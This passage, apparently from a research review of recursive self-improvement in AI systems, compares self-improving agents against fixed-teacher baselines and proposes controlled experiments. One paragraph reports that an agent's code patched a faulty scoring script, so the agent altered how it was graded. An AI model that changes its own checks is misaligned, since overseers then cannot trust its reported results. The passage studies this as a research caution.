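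The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to call either agent better. Both averages were also close to the original run's 0.778. If the tasks don't allow grades much higher than that, one agent could be a better improver even though the final grades are similar. More runs, with tests on other benchmarks, would have been too expensive.

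### A self-improving system against fixed teachers

The systems above do not change the language model's weights. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) let an agent change both its harness and its weights. Each run started from Qwen3.8-27B in a minimal harness and had up to ten rounds of three hours. In the self-improving version, each accepted system carried out the next round. In the other versions, a fixed outside agent, or teacher, made all the changes. The table shows runs that had a general goal but no target benchmark.

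| Goal | Test | Start | Self-improving | Teacher: GPT-5.6 Sol | Teacher: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 65.2% | 69.2% | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Reasoning | Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Tool use | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4% | 14.6% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Knowledge | SimpleQA | 82.0% | 88.0% | 86.6% | 82.0% |

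The self-improving version did best on three of the four tests, but this is weak evidence that updating the improver helps. The teachers are different, stronger models. They also stopped early, after one to five hours in these runs, while the self-improving system worked for 25 to 28 hours. The gain in tool use was two tasks out of 89. A fairer control would use a frozen copy of the initial Qwen system as the teacher.

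In the run aimed at knowledge, the agent first revised its harness, which raised the SimpleQA score to 85.0%. The revised system then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, which raised the score to 88.0%. Qu and colleagues did not test whether the original system would have written equally good examples. The same run lowered the score on science questions from 65.2% to 53.0%. The environment accepts any update that runs, whether or not it improves the system.

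### Whether improvement speeds up

A better improver should make progress faster, at least for a while. The learned optimisers started very slowly and then sped up. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which shows no sign of acceleration, but its outer agent never changed.

*Hyperagents* provides a more informative comparison. On the grading task, a transferred meta agent reached a score of 0.630 in 50 iterations without changing itself. A system that started from scratch and could edit its meta agent reached 0.610 in 200 iterations. When the transferred system could also edit its meta agent, it reached 0.640 in 200 iterations. The meta agents' earlier learning seems to have helped the system reach a good score sooner, without raising the final score much. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

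### The fixed outer shell

All these systems still have parts they cannot change. One could object that they are no more recursive than AlphaGo Zero, and that their designers have only moved the fixed procedure to a higher level.

| System | What the loop revises | What makes the revisions | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | The agents' learning rule | The upper-level method | That method and the games |
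| Learned optimisers of 2021 | The optimisers | Other optimisers in the population | The comparison and copying rule; the tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's harness | An agent from the archive | The archive rules, benchmark and language model |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The current meta agent | The choice of parents, the tests and the language model |
| AIDE², eight-day run | The research agent's harness | The engineers' agent | That agent, the acceptance rule and the language models |
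| RSI-Env, self-improving | The harness and the model's weights | The current harness and model | The training service and the checks on updates |

The test of Luo and colleagues addresses this by allowing a fixed outer rule as long as earlier revisions change the reviser. It separates DiscoRL and the eight-day run of AIDE², where the reviser stays the same, from the other four systems. No system could meet a test that ruled out fixed outer rules, because adding a level to revise the outer rule would only create a new outer rule, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

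The reply answers the question of classification, but a change in the reviser is easy to produce. Gaspard's upper level used Adam, which keeps running averages of past updates. Those averages change with every revision, and resetting them might make the next revision slightly worse. R1, read literally, could therefore hold for a system whose outer method is fixed. R2 would still fail, because Adam does not use its averages to revise Adam. Luo and colleagues themselves distinguish changing an improver's knowledge or tools from showing that it has improved, which requires a controlled comparison.

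The reply also leaves open how much of the progress comes from the shell. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, removing the fixed archive lowered the SWE-bench score by 27 points, while keeping the modifier fixed lowered it by 11. The frozen language model also limits what any edit to the harness can achieve. An objector who grants that *Hyperagents* improved an improver can still argue that the parts people designed produce most of the progress and limit how far it can go.

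The shell can also be less fixed than its designers intended. One task in AIDE² had a faulty scoring script that failed every test case if a single case crashed, and the final agent's program included a patch that prevented this. The patch was a repair, but it means that an agent's code could affect how the system scored it. Researchers therefore have to check whether the shell is really fixed.

### A control for self-play

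The same kinds of comparison would work for AlphaGo Zero or the Hex player, where the improver in the broad sense is the network that generates the data. Improvement@k suggests the basic design, which is to freeze the improver, give it a standard learner and measure the gain:

1. Run the loop as usual and save the network after, say, rounds 2 and 10.
2. Make identical copies of a beginner. Do the same with an intermediate player, in case the later network's games are too advanced for a beginner.
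3. Freeze the saved networks. Let each one generate training games with the same search and the same total computation.
4. Train one copy of each learner on each network's games, with the same loss and the same number of steps.
5. Test the learners without search against a fixed set of opponents from outside the run. In a small game, also compare their moves with a perfect solver's, since opponents trained by self-play may share a weakness.
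6. Repeat with about ten random seeds, using the same seeds for both networks, so that the results form pairs.

A further comparison would show why a beginner learns more from one network's games than from the other's. The two networks differ in the positions they reach and in the moves their searches recommend, which serve as labels. Researchers can separate these effects by having one network's search label positions from the other's games. Suppose a beginner reaches 1500 Elo when positions and labels both come from round 2, and 1700 when both come from round 10. If it reaches 1650 with round 10's labels on round 2's positions, and 1540 with round 2's labels on round 10's positions, then better labels alone add 150 points, better positions alone add 40, and using both adds another 10.

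The whole loop also needs the fixed-improver control that the Hex experiments lacked. From round 2, researchers would continue two copies of the run with equal computation. One would keep updating the data generator, and the other would freeze it, as in DAgger. Repeating the comparison from round 10 would show whether updating the data generator becomes more or less valuable as play improves.

For a language model, the saved models would attempt the same problems with the same number of samples, and copies of the base model would train on the accepted solutions. The ReST-EM experiment was close to this design, but it ran only once. A second version should also equalise the number of accepted solutions per problem, to separate the effect of better solutions from that of having more of them.

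In standard self-play, the improver in the narrow sense, meaning the training procedure, is the same in round 10 as in round 0, apart from scheduled changes and the threshold for resigning. Swapping the two rounds' procedures could therefore make no difference, so there is no need to test it. An experiment is needed only if the loop contains something that revises its training code, such as a meta agent that edits the search and the loss.

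Researchers could let such an agent revise the training code for Hex, then move it to Connect Four. One copy would keep what it had learned, and another would be reset to its initial state. Both would receive the same default code and the same record of failures, and propose the same number of revisions. Researchers would score each revision by using it to train a new player from scratch and measuring that player's strength. This would test R1. To test R2, each copy would first use its knowledge to revise the same parent agent, and the resulting agents would then propose the training code. They would also have to beat the unrevised parent. Even the test of R1 would take a lot of compute, because every score requires a training run. Ten pairs of agents with ten revisions each would need 200 runs, about as many as Jones carried out for the scaling study in Hex.
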